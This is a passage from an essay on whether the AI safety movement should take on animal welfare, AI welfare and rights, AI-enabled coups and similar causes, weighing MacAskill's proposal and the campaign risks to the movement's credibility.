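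Asking companies to train their models in favour of animals carries a different risk. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, which tests AI systems, has warned that if AI companies begin to accept requests about their models' values, every interest group will make such requests. Animal advocates have less power than most of their rivals and could regret making the first ones.

Animals may not need special treatment, either. Anthropic added the welfare of animals and "all sentient beings" to a list in Claude's constitution of things Claude should weigh. One advocate at first credited this addition with Claude's better scores on tests about harm to animals. After more research, he decided that Anthropic's general way of teaching values was the more likely explanation.

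Animal work would do little harm to the field's credibility as long as it is limited to training and testing. A chatbot that lectured people about meat would help opponents, and the LessWrong post predicts that companies would respond to complaints by training concern for animals out of their models. The post therefore suggests asking people to agree that animals should matter in a rich future, which is much easier than asking them to become vegan now.

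### MacAskill's wider list

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, proposed in October 2025 that the movement take on many such subjects at once. In *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI*, he rejected both letting the movement fade away and returning it to its older causes, such as global health. He wanted it to help the whole transition to advanced AI go well. Besides AI safety, his list of neglected subjects included the character of AI systems, their welfare and rights, coups carried out with AI, and the governance of space.

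His case rests on the kind of people effective altruism attracts. These subjects are new and confusing, with few experts, and somebody has to work on them before they offer careers or prestige. Effective altruists did that for AI safety when hardly anyone else took it seriously. Giving each subject its own name might also reduce how much the term "AI safety" has to cover, which is already too much.

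One objection to adding subjects is Delaney's case for waiting, which applies to some subjects more than others. Superintelligent systems might later answer questions about consciousness, but they can't prevent a coup that has already happened. A second objection is that the people best able to study coups or AI character may already be doing useful work on loss of control, and adding subjects could draw them away from it.

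Broadening the field can also keep newcomers from learning about its original subject. One effective altruist describes meeting several impressive graduates of an introductory AI safety course who seemed unaware of existential risk. The course's summary reading on the risks had begun with discrimination, copyright and invasions of privacy. MacAskill's list mostly leaves out such present harms, but "helping the transition go well" is vague enough to include them.

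The same person also worries that the movement is narrowing. He says that many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, and that the most prominent of them no longer spend time comparing it with other ways of doing good. People who joined only to work on AI may have little interest in animals or digital minds, and might see MacAskill's list as a distraction.

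MacAskill's proposal is for effective altruism, so a safety organisation doesn't have to adopt any of it. But outsiders may not distinguish effective altruism from AI safety, since the two movements share people and funders. The rights of AI systems would be the easiest part of the proposal for an opponent to ridicule, so a group that wants a treaty on superintelligence would have good reason to avoid being associated with it.

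### Research agendas and campaign demands

Researchers can study AI welfare without favoring an answer. They can test whether a model's reports about itself are accurate, and drop the subject if they aren't. Campaigners have to ask someone to act, and it is hard to ask a senator to protect AI systems that may have no welfare to protect.

Delaney would postpone most of the hard technical and philosophical work on AI welfare and put strategy, policy and alliances first. But he has in mind quiet work with fairly small groups, such as AI company staff and influential people in politics, and he warns against controversial demands like writing AI rights into law. He prefers small measures such as letting a model leave an abusive conversation. Anthropic gave some models this ability in 2025 and described it mainly as exploratory work on welfare that was also relevant to alignment.

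The row over Anthropic's cruelty ban shows that a small measure can attract a lot of attention. Sebo thinks such precautions have few downsides, and that may be true for the users and the models. But the publicity hurts a company that also wants governments to believe its warnings about catastrophe, and it would probably do less harm if universities or separate institutes did most of the work. Their research would become public too, but people expect academics to study strange questions and don't usually take it as a sign of poor judgment by the university.

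Concentrated power suits a public campaign much better than AI welfare or animals do. People already understand tyranny, and a legislature can require outside inspections or forbid hidden loyalties in AI models without settling any question about consciousness. A campaign can ask for both measures even if its researchers disagree about how many developers there should be. For animals, the useful next step is probably a benchmark or an experiment on how models generalise, neither of which needs a public campaign.

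A campaigner who briefs a senator about superintelligence may still be asked whether chatbots have feelings. The campaigner can honestly answer that nobody knows and that other people are studying it, which leaves nearly all of a half-hour meeting to discuss a treaty.
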